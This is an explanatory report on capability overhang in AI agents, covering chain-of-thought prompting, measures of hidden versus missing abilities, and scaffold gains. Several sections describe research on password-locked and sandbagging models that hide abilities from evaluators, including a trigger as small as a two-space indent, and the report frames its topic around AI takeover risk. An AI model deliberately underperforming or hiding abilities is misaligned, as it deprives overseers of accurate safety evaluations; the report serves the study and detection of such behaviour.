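# Capability overhang in AI agents: does finding hidden abilities early lower or raise existential risk?

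## What is a capability overhang?

A capability overhang is ability that existing AI models or computer hardware could support but that nobody has yet drawn out. It matters for AI safety because developers, regulators and the public mostly judge a model by what they have seen it do. If a better prompt or better tools would let the same model do much more, people are underestimating it, and what it does in practice can increase without anyone training a new model.

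### Models, tokens and training

The systems discussed here are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A token is a small unit of text, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. To produce a sentence, a computer picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

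Developers build a model in two stages. The first, the main training run, is long and expensive. An algorithm feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more likely. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a study of language models as checkers of blockchain programs, describes the result as a system that captures statistical regularities in text. Nobody draws up a list of skills beforehand. The model picks up arithmetic, French or chemistry to the extent that these help with prediction, and its developers find out afterwards how much of each it has learned.

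Later training shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it to imitate example conversations, or they adjust its parameters towards answers that people or programs score highly. This turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that follows instructions. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so a user who wants better results can change only the model's input and what happens to its output.

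Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Much of it involves prompts (the text a user or program gives the model), tools and computing time, though researchers also use short bursts of extra training.

### From model to agent

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop where it uses tools and receives the results. This program, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and checks.

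Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent why the March total in a sales file looks too low. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the question, a description of two tools (one opens files, the other runs short programs) and the format for requesting them. The model first outputs a request to open the file, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the prompt. On the next pass, the model outputs a program that adds up the March sales. The scaffold runs it and adds the result, which is 1,200 higher than the total in the file. The model then outputs a second program to look for odd entries, which finds one sale of 1,200 that someone had entered as text, so the spreadsheet's sum skipped it. On the last pass, the model outputs an explanation for the shopkeeper with no tool request, so the scaffold stops.

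Without the tool that runs programs, the same model would have had to add the column by predicting the digits of the answer, and might well have got it wrong. An extra instruction to recalculate the total after any repair would lead the agent to catch some of its mistakes. The model's parameters are identical in all these versions, so a test score always measures a model and its scaffold together.

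Agents do much more than this in real runs. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton business school, describes giving OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the text of a forthcoming book and asking for a trailer told from an AI's point of view. The agent wrote a script, built an animated scene in Blender (a sophisticated 3D modelling program), worked out how to generate voices, music and sound effects, and delivered the film after 45 minutes. Mollick had not known beforehand that the model could operate Blender.

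### Three uses of the word

Writers apply "overhang" to three different gaps, one of which is a hardware overhang. *Deployment Overhang*, an entry in the online glossary Orange Pill Wiki, says this exists when hardware is more capable than the available algorithms can fully use. If researchers then found a training method that needed a tenth of the computation, they could immediately run it on machines already in data centres. People debating whether a pause in AI development would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later are usually referring to this kind of overhang.

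"Overhang" can also mean abilities hidden inside models that already exist, as it does in this report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used it this way in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor the firms deploying the model knew the full extent of its abilities, and that people would discover them collectively over the coming years. He also wrote that nobody can know all the ways a model could be misused without knowing everything it can do.

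In business writing, the term more often refers to a gap in how people use AI. Mollick defines the capability overhang as the distance between what models can do and what almost anyone is doing with them. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) gives examples of companies where a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. Executives at these companies can see what the teams are able to do, but have not worked out how to organise 10,000 employees to benefit from it. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), by the writer of the business newsletter Stratechery, describes overhangs as a strategic problem for the leading AI companies. It argues that overhangs have formed because models improve so fast, and that slower improvement would give the companies time to reduce them.

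The difference between a hidden ability and an unused one comes down to whether anybody has yet found a way to get at it. An ability stops being hidden on the day that one person makes the model show it, and it may then go unused for years. The border is easy to cross without noticing, and Mollick's own usage crosses it. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a Wall Street Journal columnist, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, discovered a way to get finished, bug-free programs out of it without human intervention. Mollick called this a great example of capability overhang, and here the method itself was new. Thompson's account has a similar case in it: what made Anthropic's Opus 4.5 so useful in late 2025, on this telling, was less the model than changes to the Claude Code harness. (Thompson has since wavered over how much it matters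 that the AI companies supply the harness themselves, having managed to build one.)

The two gaps need different responses. Training staff and reorganising firms can close a gap in use, but they do nothing about an ability that no one has found. A safety test will also miss such an ability if the testers do not find the right method.

### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

The best-documented hidden ability is GPT-3's ability to solve arithmetic problems by working through them in steps. When OpenAI announced the model in May 2020, it was fluent but failed most simple arithmetic problems, including multiplication, and OpenAI's paper recorded the failure. By July, early users had found a way around it, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, an online history of the technique. They set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through a problem one step at a time, and GPT-3 could then often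 solve problems it had failed when it had to answer at once. Some of these users had access through OpenAI's programming interface, and others were playing AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

These early attempts took patience. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one. Its author wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by a recursive method and asked the model to break the job into steps. The model explained the first step wrongly but recovered with further prompting. The author ended up running two copies of GPT-3, one to pick out the first item on the list and one to keep the running total. This worked, except that large additions still went wrong. In the comments, the author said they had almost quit several times. One reader tried the same kind of question, got a muddled answer and asked whether a tutorial existed.

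Access to GPT-3 was limited and the trick was unreliable, which may be why only enthusiasts took an interest in it for a year and a half. Academic groups then rediscovered it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave it its lasting name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems, with the working written out, before each new question. With only eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a standard set of mathematical word problems.

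A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could reason step by step without the examples. The method runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with a chain of reasoning. A program then pastes that reasoning into a second prompt, which ends with words such as "Therefore, the answer is", and the model completes the sentence. The main experiments used text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 with additional training. The scores below are historical and don't show how well current models perform.

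| Test | What it asks for | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Word problems with several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | Harder word problems | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Last Letter | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Coin Flip | Whether a coin is still heads up after four turns | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| SingleEq | Easy one-step sums | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub | Easy one-step sums | 72.2 | 69.6 |
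| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The extra sentence helped on problems that take several steps. On one-step sums it moved scores about three points up or down, and on questions of everyday knowledge it lowered them slightly. The steps mattered much more than the examples. Eight solved problems raised the MultiArith score to only 33.8% when the working was left out and to 93.0% when it was included.

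Reasoning did not account for all of the gap, though. Coin Flip has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%, and a score of 12.8% suggests a problem with how the test collected answers. When Kojima and colleagues changed the few words that asked for the final answer, the direct score rose to 53.8%, against 87.8% with reasoning. On StrategyQA, another set of commonsense questions, the same change raised the direct score from 12.7% to 54.3%, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared. On MultiArith, reasoning still made a large difference, with a direct score of 22.7% against 79.3% with reasoning.

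Combining methods of this kind can improve results further. PaLM solved 12.5% of the GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 43.0% with the extra sentence. It solved 70.1% when the researchers also sampled several chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common answer. The model's parameters were the same throughout.

*NN Inner Monologue* offers a toy model of why writing out the steps helps. If each of n steps in a calculation is correct with probability P, the whole calculation is correct with probability Pⁿ. Breaking a problem into easier steps raises P, and the gain compounds. With five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct result from about 60% to about 95%. Very small models gain little because they fail too often even on the easy steps. The page also offers a guess about why GPT-3 did not write out its steps unprompted. The model had no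 working memory other than the text it had already produced, and people seldom show their working in the kind of writing it had learned to imitate, so it tried to give the answer immediately, which it could not compute in one go.

Developers have since built the method into training, so users no longer need to type the sentence that triggers it. By 2023, according to the same history, training models on written-out reasoning had become standard. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which produced lines of "thinking" for several seconds before it answered. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces o1's development over four years from earlier attempts to make models write out their steps, though many people took it for a sudden invention. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning models as specially trained variants of ordinary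 language models, and reports that one of OpenAI's solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026.

### Two claims about early discovery

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects. The existential risk from AI that worries researchers most is a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people and people cannot win it back.

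One view is that if today's models do contain large hidden abilities, people should find them soon to avoid a later surprise. On this view, as the commercial rewards grow, somebody will make the easy improvements that nobody has made yet, perhaps many of them within a short time and on much stronger models. Making them now, while models are weaker, leaves fewer to be made suddenly later. It also shows governments and developers what they are dealing with while they still have time to prepare. Some who hold this view add that slower progress later will partly offset any speedup today.

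The opposing view is that early discovery makes a dangerous improvement available to everyone. Prompts are text and scaffolds are ordinary programs, so either can spread around the world in a day. Both may also work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and no developer can recall. In addition, a striking result attracts money and researchers to the field, which may bring dangerous systems sooner without making anyone better prepared for them.

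GPT-3's history gives some support to each. Hobbyists found step-by-step reasoning within about two months, with no special equipment, so any one laboratory would probably have achieved little by keeping quiet about it. But the method continued to yield gains after its discovery, as developers trained it into their models and it became the basis of systems far more capable than GPT-3.

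## How can a hidden ability be told from a missing one?

When GPT-3 failed at multiplication, it might have had no workable method for multiplying, or it might have had one that ordinary questions did not bring out. Its wrong answers would have looked the same in either case. Step-by-step prompts later showed that it had a workable method, but only because some hobbyists happened to find those prompts.

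*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines when a model has an ability and when that ability is hidden. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. The ability is hidden from anyone, such as a developer or an auditor, who does not know a prompt that works. A prompt is not reasonable if it does the task itself. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not contain a French–English dictionary.

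These definitions exclude abilities that no prompt brings out but that a little extra training would. With an open-weight model, those abilities matter just as much, because anyone can run the training.

Whether an ability is hidden or missing largely determines who can obtain it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability may take very little data and computation to bring out, so people with limited resources could do it. A missing ability has to be taught, which takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Suppose a model fails at some dangerous task in laboratory chemistry. If the ability is hidden, a single shared prompt could make it available to every user of the model. If it is missing, someone has to collect a large set of correct worked examples, which takes expertise, and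 train the model on them, though they could share the retrained model afterwards.

### Counting the bits

Fine-tuning a model, which means briefly training it further on examples of a task, can bring out an ability it already had or teach it a new one. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the ability was hidden or missing. To help tell the two apart, Donoway and colleagues measure how much information the model has to absorb from the examples in order to improve, which they call excess description length (EDL).

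It relies on a link between prediction and compression. During training, the lower the probability the model gives the right answer, the higher the loss on that example. If that probability is p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and 1/16 gives 4 bits.

The loss is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice has a list of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of a model. Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible, so she uses a code with shorter strings for answers to which the model assigns higher probability. With the best such code, an answer of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and later answers take fewer bits. By the end of the list, Bob has the same trained model as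 Alice, although she never sent him any parameters. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the training data.

Not all of those bits went into improving the model. Even the finished model cannot predict every answer with certainty, so some of the cost would remain however well it had learned. Donoway and colleagues subtract that part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

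Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new test questions.

An invented example shows what the formula measures. Each question consists of a Welsh word and sixteen numbered English words, with no instructions, and the right answer is the number of the correct translation. The questions cover 1,000 Welsh words, and the training set has 10,000 questions. Before training, two models give each of the sixteen numbers equal probability, so both have a loss of 4 bits per question. After training, both have a test loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87% for the right answer.

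One of the models learned Welsh in its main training run and only has to learn that the task is translation. Its loss is 4 bits on the first question, 0.7 on the second and 0.2 from then on, so its EDL is 3.8 + 0.5 = 4.3 bits. The other model has no Welsh. Its loss is 4 bits the first time each word appears and, as a simplification, 0.2 bits every time after that. Over 1,000 different words, its EDL is 1,000 × 3.8 = 3,800 bits. The two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, but the model without Welsh had to learn nearly 900 times as much information.

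One answer can help the model that already knows Welsh so much because, as Donoway and colleagues explain, an example can settle which of several known tasks a model should perform. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably output "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single solved example shows which kind of answer is wanted, and the model can then use everything it has already learned about addition.

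Memorising does not raise the EDL. If the answers in the training data are random, a model may memorise them, but its loss on new questions does not fall, so the EDL is about zero.

The EDL per training question also changes differently in the two cases as the training set grows. For the model that already knows Welsh, it falls from the start, because almost everything useful was in the first two questions. The model that doesn't know Welsh gains little from a small training set, since most test questions are about words it hasn't seen. Each added question then helps more than the last, until the training set covers most of the vocabulary and further questions become repetitive. In Donoway and colleagues' formula for tasks of this kind, the EDL per question peaks when there are about 1.8 times as many training questions as things to learn, or roughly 1,800 questions in the Welsh example.

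In real tasks, a model may have to learn a form of words, such as "The answer is 7", as well as how to find the answer. Learning the form can produce a burst of improvement early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself. A similar problem distorted GPT-3's score on the coin-flip questions, which jumped when researchers reworded the request for the final answer.

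The researchers also preview experiments on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and on a model trained on simple stories. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, the EDL per token fell steadily with more data where the model already had the ability, and rose at first where the model lacked it. The most persuasive experiment changed what a model had learned beforehand. The researchers took a task that the model had to be taught and first trained the model on a skill the task depends on, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols. The task then behaved like one that needed only elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers added the hidden ability themselves and saw the measure change.

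*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies EDL to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex reasoning as well as arithmetic. It reports that a few bits from a single example could in many cases unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

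### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit what training can add is to limit how many parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) does this by training only randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training between a few thousand and some tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The results followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This pattern held across subjects, question formats, model sizes and model families.

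Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is too little to contain a course in mathematics or science, so most of what the fine-tuned models could do must already have been in the frozen parameters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added just 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is an open-weight model with 7.6 billion parameters. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of each number across the whole model, so changing one shifts many existing parameters together. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76% to 91%.

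That result depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. When the researchers instead trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation wastes the numbers' limited capacity, because the model has to absorb every detail of the example, including its wording, while a reward indicates only whether the answer was right. They also suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so the 13 numbers only have to change its style, for instance towards longer answers with more working.

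The team ran another series of tests on harder problems. The scores below are percentages. Another group measured the scores for no training and for full training.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

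Averaged over the six tests, all in mathematics, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the benefit of full training, and training 196 gave 87%. On GSM8K, the untrained model scores 88.2% in this set-up and 76% in the other, so some of the headline 15-point gain may have come from how the questions were posed and the answers read. The Qwen models' main training data may also have included similar problems, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. If so, part of what the later training brought out was memory of those problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

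Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best score. If the trend continues, people will be able to alter the most capable models with the smallest files.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests that no sharp line separates a hidden ability, which a small change can bring out, from a missing one. It measures an ability by the length of the shortest program that would adapt a given model to perform the task well. Programs of a few kilobytes could be enough for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, but the length depended heavily on how far the model's training had gone. After the main training run alone, strong performance was possible but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Later training cut this to less than a kilobyte. An ability that takes a gigabyte to bring out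 is hidden only in a very weak sense, and for most people it is effectively missing.

The amount of training data also makes it harder to tell a hidden ability from a missing one. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a way to train a model without any correct answers, by feeding its own predictions back to it as examples for the next round and making them logically consistent with one another. With about 2,000 training questions, this method recovered 91–99% of the improvement that came from training on correct answers, but the advantage of training on correct answers grew with about 30,000. One plausible reading is that the first couple of thousand examples mostly brought out what the models could already do, and the rest increasingly taught them something new.

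### Abilities behind a password

Nobody knows for certain which abilities are hidden in an ordinary model, so nobody can say how much an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose. They trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek learned to write code as bad as that of Pythia, a 1-billion-parameter model, without the password. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without using the password, and compared the results with the answers the password produced.

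Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one part of a subject unlocked the others, and training could even unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised performance above that model's level but not to the full ability, however many the researchers added. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the ability without good demonstrations, as long as the weaker ones used to start it were not too poor.

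Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the lock stronger. Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's outputs. Their version adds a technique called circuit-breaking, which trains the internal activity of the model to differ as well when the password is absent. They compared three approaches:

- Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, even from the circuit-broken models.
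- Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. It failed on the multiple-choice questions.
- Fine-tuning was the only approach that recovered the ability from the circuit-broken model on a programming task.

Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever the tester has the necessary access. An easier method is to write the first few words of the model's response and let the model continue. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this recovers part of a locked ability without training or demonstrations.

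Prompting may have restored performance on multiple-choice questions but not on programming because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program has to be correct throughout. Later work suggests that prompting is generally unreliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model so that, without their passwords, they imitated an 8-billion-parameter one. A separate team, which did not know the passwords, tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. One locked model, Cedar, improved less with these prompts than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model did.

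The other locked model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text that described its tools. Training Oak on demonstrations from other kinds of task had no effect on its puzzle performance. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had unlocked abilities in earlier studies, unlocked neither model. But training on a single correct demonstration of the right task, repeated many times, fully recovered the hidden performance of both.

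The demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. Some models with no lock also improved, by around 10 points on certain tests. These gains might come from natural hidden abilities, but a test of noughts and crosses shows that they need not. One demonstration took most models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. By the measure of information alone, that looks just like elicitation. To conclude that a model had the skill all along, a tester also has to check that it succeeds on problems where copying would not help.

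### What a failed search leaves open

If a reasonable prompt makes a model solve a varied set of new problems, the model has the ability, even if it fails later. Absence is harder to prove. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model lacks an ability only if no reasonable prompt would bring it out, and nobody can try them all. Oak's lock is artificial, but it shows that a change as small as removing two spaces can be enough to bring out an ability, and few testers would think to try that.

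Fine-tuning is a stronger test because it does not depend on guessing the right prompt. But training by imitation needs good demonstrations, which people may be unable to write for tasks the model could do better than they can. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to judge answers, and it can only strengthen good answers that the model sometimes produces. If the model never produces one, there is nothing to strengthen, whether the ability is hidden or missing.

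EDL does not remove the difficulty. If training fails and the loss never falls, every term in the sum is close to zero, as it is for random answers, so the result is no evidence of what the model might have done under better training. A large EDL is also ambiguous because, as Donoway and colleagues stress, the figure depends on the training method. A badly chosen learning rate can inflate it, so a model that seems to be learning a new ability may have had the ability already and been trained inefficiently. A measured EDL therefore shows how much information was enough with one method, and another might need far less. Their analysis also covers only training on given answers, so it does not yet extend to reinforcement learning, which produced the largest gains with 13 parameters.

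The locked models provide the best evidence on how often a search fails, but they may not resemble natural cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. Both of their locked models also came from the same Llama model. A method that unlocks every model researchers have locked could still miss an ability hidden in some other way.

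If fine-tuning on plenty of good demonstrations barely raises a model's score, it is less likely that someone could bring out the ability with little effort, though how far a safety decision can rely on this is less clear. The result covers only what prompting or changing the model's parameters can bring out. As Greenblatt and colleagues note, fine-tuning gives no estimate of what the same model could do with tools or a better scaffold.

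## How much do scaffolds and tools add to an existing model?

Most people who want more from a model write a better program around it rather than change its parameters, which requires only the ability to send the model text. Researchers have measured the gain many times, with results ranging from nothing to more than 30 percentage points on the same test with the same model. Much of this variation comes from differences in how weak the starting scaffold was, what the task demanded, and how far the developer had already trained the model to act as an agent.

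### The parts of a scaffold

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) says that a language model without a scaffold is poorly suited to tasks that have several subtasks, need trial and error, take a long time, or depend on memory. Each part of a scaffold addresses one or more of these problems.

The simplest kind of scaffold, called ReAct, is little more than the action loop, in which the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. This lets the model recover from mistakes, which it couldn't do if it had to answer in one go. For example, it can run a program it wrote, read the error message and try again.

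Tools make up for what models do badly or cannot do at all. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, a search engine supplies facts missing from the training data, and a command line lets the agent run programs on a computer.

A planner makes the model write down its steps before it acts, which should keep an agent from losing track of its goal during a long task. AutoGPT, a popular agent program of 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store the list and work through it.

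One bad action, such as deleting the wrong file, can ruin a run. Some scaffolds therefore have the model propose several actions and use a rater to pick one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, built one such scaffold, called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

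Sub-agents and memory both help an agent work within the limit on how much text a model can take in. Every result is added to the prompt, so a long run fills it with old material. A sub-agent is a new copy of the model with its own prompt. Claude Code's main agent can send one to search a large codebase and get back only what it found. Memory is a store outside the prompt that the agent can write to and read from later. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saved each piece of code that worked as a skill, then combined saved skills into harder ones.

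Any of these parts can cause new failures. In one METR test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code and detected only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted that solution instead of going back. In another test, the agent could query an unknown function only a limited number of times. It used most of its queries in an automated script that never printed the results, so those queries gave it no information.

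### Converting gains into training computation

A 10-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a 10-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to bring the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps, which Toolformer, a 2023 model with tools, illustrates well:

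1. Take a model that used an amount of training computation C, and measure its performance without the enhancement. Toolformer's starting point was GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, whose training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations.
2. Measure the same model's performance with the enhancement. Here, this was a short round of fine-tuning that taught the model to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar.
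3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, yet it scored below Toolformer on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. C′ must therefore be more than 3.1 × 10²³.
4. Divide C′ by C. The compute-equivalent gain is more than 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²², or a little over 20.

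How much tools add depends heavily on the task. On one set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times as much computation, so the gain from tools was equivalent to at least a sevenfold increase in training computation. In translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it had a translation tool, so there was almost no gain.

These are some of the other estimates, all for models from 2023 or earlier. The training cost is a share of the original training run's cost, and the running cost is a multiple of what the model cost to run before.

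| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: five tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
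| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. When the survey appeared, the computation to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Few organisations could afford that, but many could afford 1% of it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers leave a margin of safety when they test a model for dangerous abilities.

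They also warn against relying on any single estimate. They ran no experiments, and the published results they used came from researchers who had reason to choose tests on which their methods did well. The formula assumes that every model made the best use of its training computation, but the largest PaLM model, the comparison for step-by-step reasoning, was trained on too little text for its size. The figure of 9 is therefore too high, and data from newer models showed much smaller gains.

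A value can also be high because extra training hardly helps on a particular test, which makes C′ enormous even if the enhancement does little. The calculated gain for fine-tuning plus majority voting on a mathematics test was 1,200,000. We also can't simply multiply the gains from several enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each one adds less when a model already has others, but they did not have the data to check.

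The measure can't be calculated for most agents. A bare model can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require these, and C′ does not exist. LATS is an exception because its programming test requires only a short piece of code, which a bare model can write. To find out what scaffolds add to agents in general, researchers have to compare different scaffolds on the same tasks.

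### METR's two comparisons

METR made such a comparison in March 2024, using 195 tasks from 12 groups. Agents had to build simple web servers, repair broken ones, copy a small online game, solve programming puzzles, make rough numerical estimates and answer questions that might need a web search. METR had not used these tasks in its earlier work on agents.

The researchers first tested GPT-4 as it came out of its main training run, in a basic scaffold whose only tools were a command line and a way to run Python programs. It completed 5% of the tasks. They then tested later versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold. By the June 2023 version, OpenAI's additional training had raised the success rate to 30%.

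METR next kept that model fixed and improved the scaffold in three stages. The first used OpenAI's own format for conversations and tool requests. The second added better prompts and tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and images. In the third, the model generated eight possible actions at each step, and a rating model trained on 8,947 human judgements chose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each figure had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

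OpenAI's training therefore helped about three times as much as METR's scaffold work, and about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the software library LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so a badly chosen scaffold can hide ability that a simple one would show.

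The gap between 5% and 30% is probably too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had partly chosen tasks on which agents of this level would sometimes succeed. The 8-point gain from scaffolds could be too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left many obvious techniques untried. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once it has been competently trained for the role, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

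In February 2026, METR compared the scaffolds it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe, with the ones that AI companies sell. METR reports an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. People had often objected that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would do much better than METR's usual scaffolds because they had received so much commercial development.

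The researchers ran Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. They then randomly resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but that difference is not statistically significant either. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result, so a shortage of tokens does not explain its lack of a clear advantage.

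METR's result seems to conflict with Thompson's account, in which changes to Claude Code did more than the model to make Opus 4.5 useful. But METR's agents worked alone, whereas people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. A scaffold can make an agent much easier to work with without improving what it achieves unsupervised. Unsupervised performance matters more for the risk of a takeover by AI systems. For misuse, where a person directs the agent, METR's test may miss part of what a good scaffold adds.

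### Evidence for larger effects

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports the most frequently cited large gap between scaffolds. The gap was measured on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects for agents to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of them with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

Scaffold design accounts for only part of that 29-point difference. The best scaffolds usually also gave a model more computation per problem. They contained knowledge about the test too, such as separate prompts for locating the fault, writing test cases and trying again. The result shows what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do when people prepared it for one kind of job, and assuming a similar gain on other jobs would be risky.

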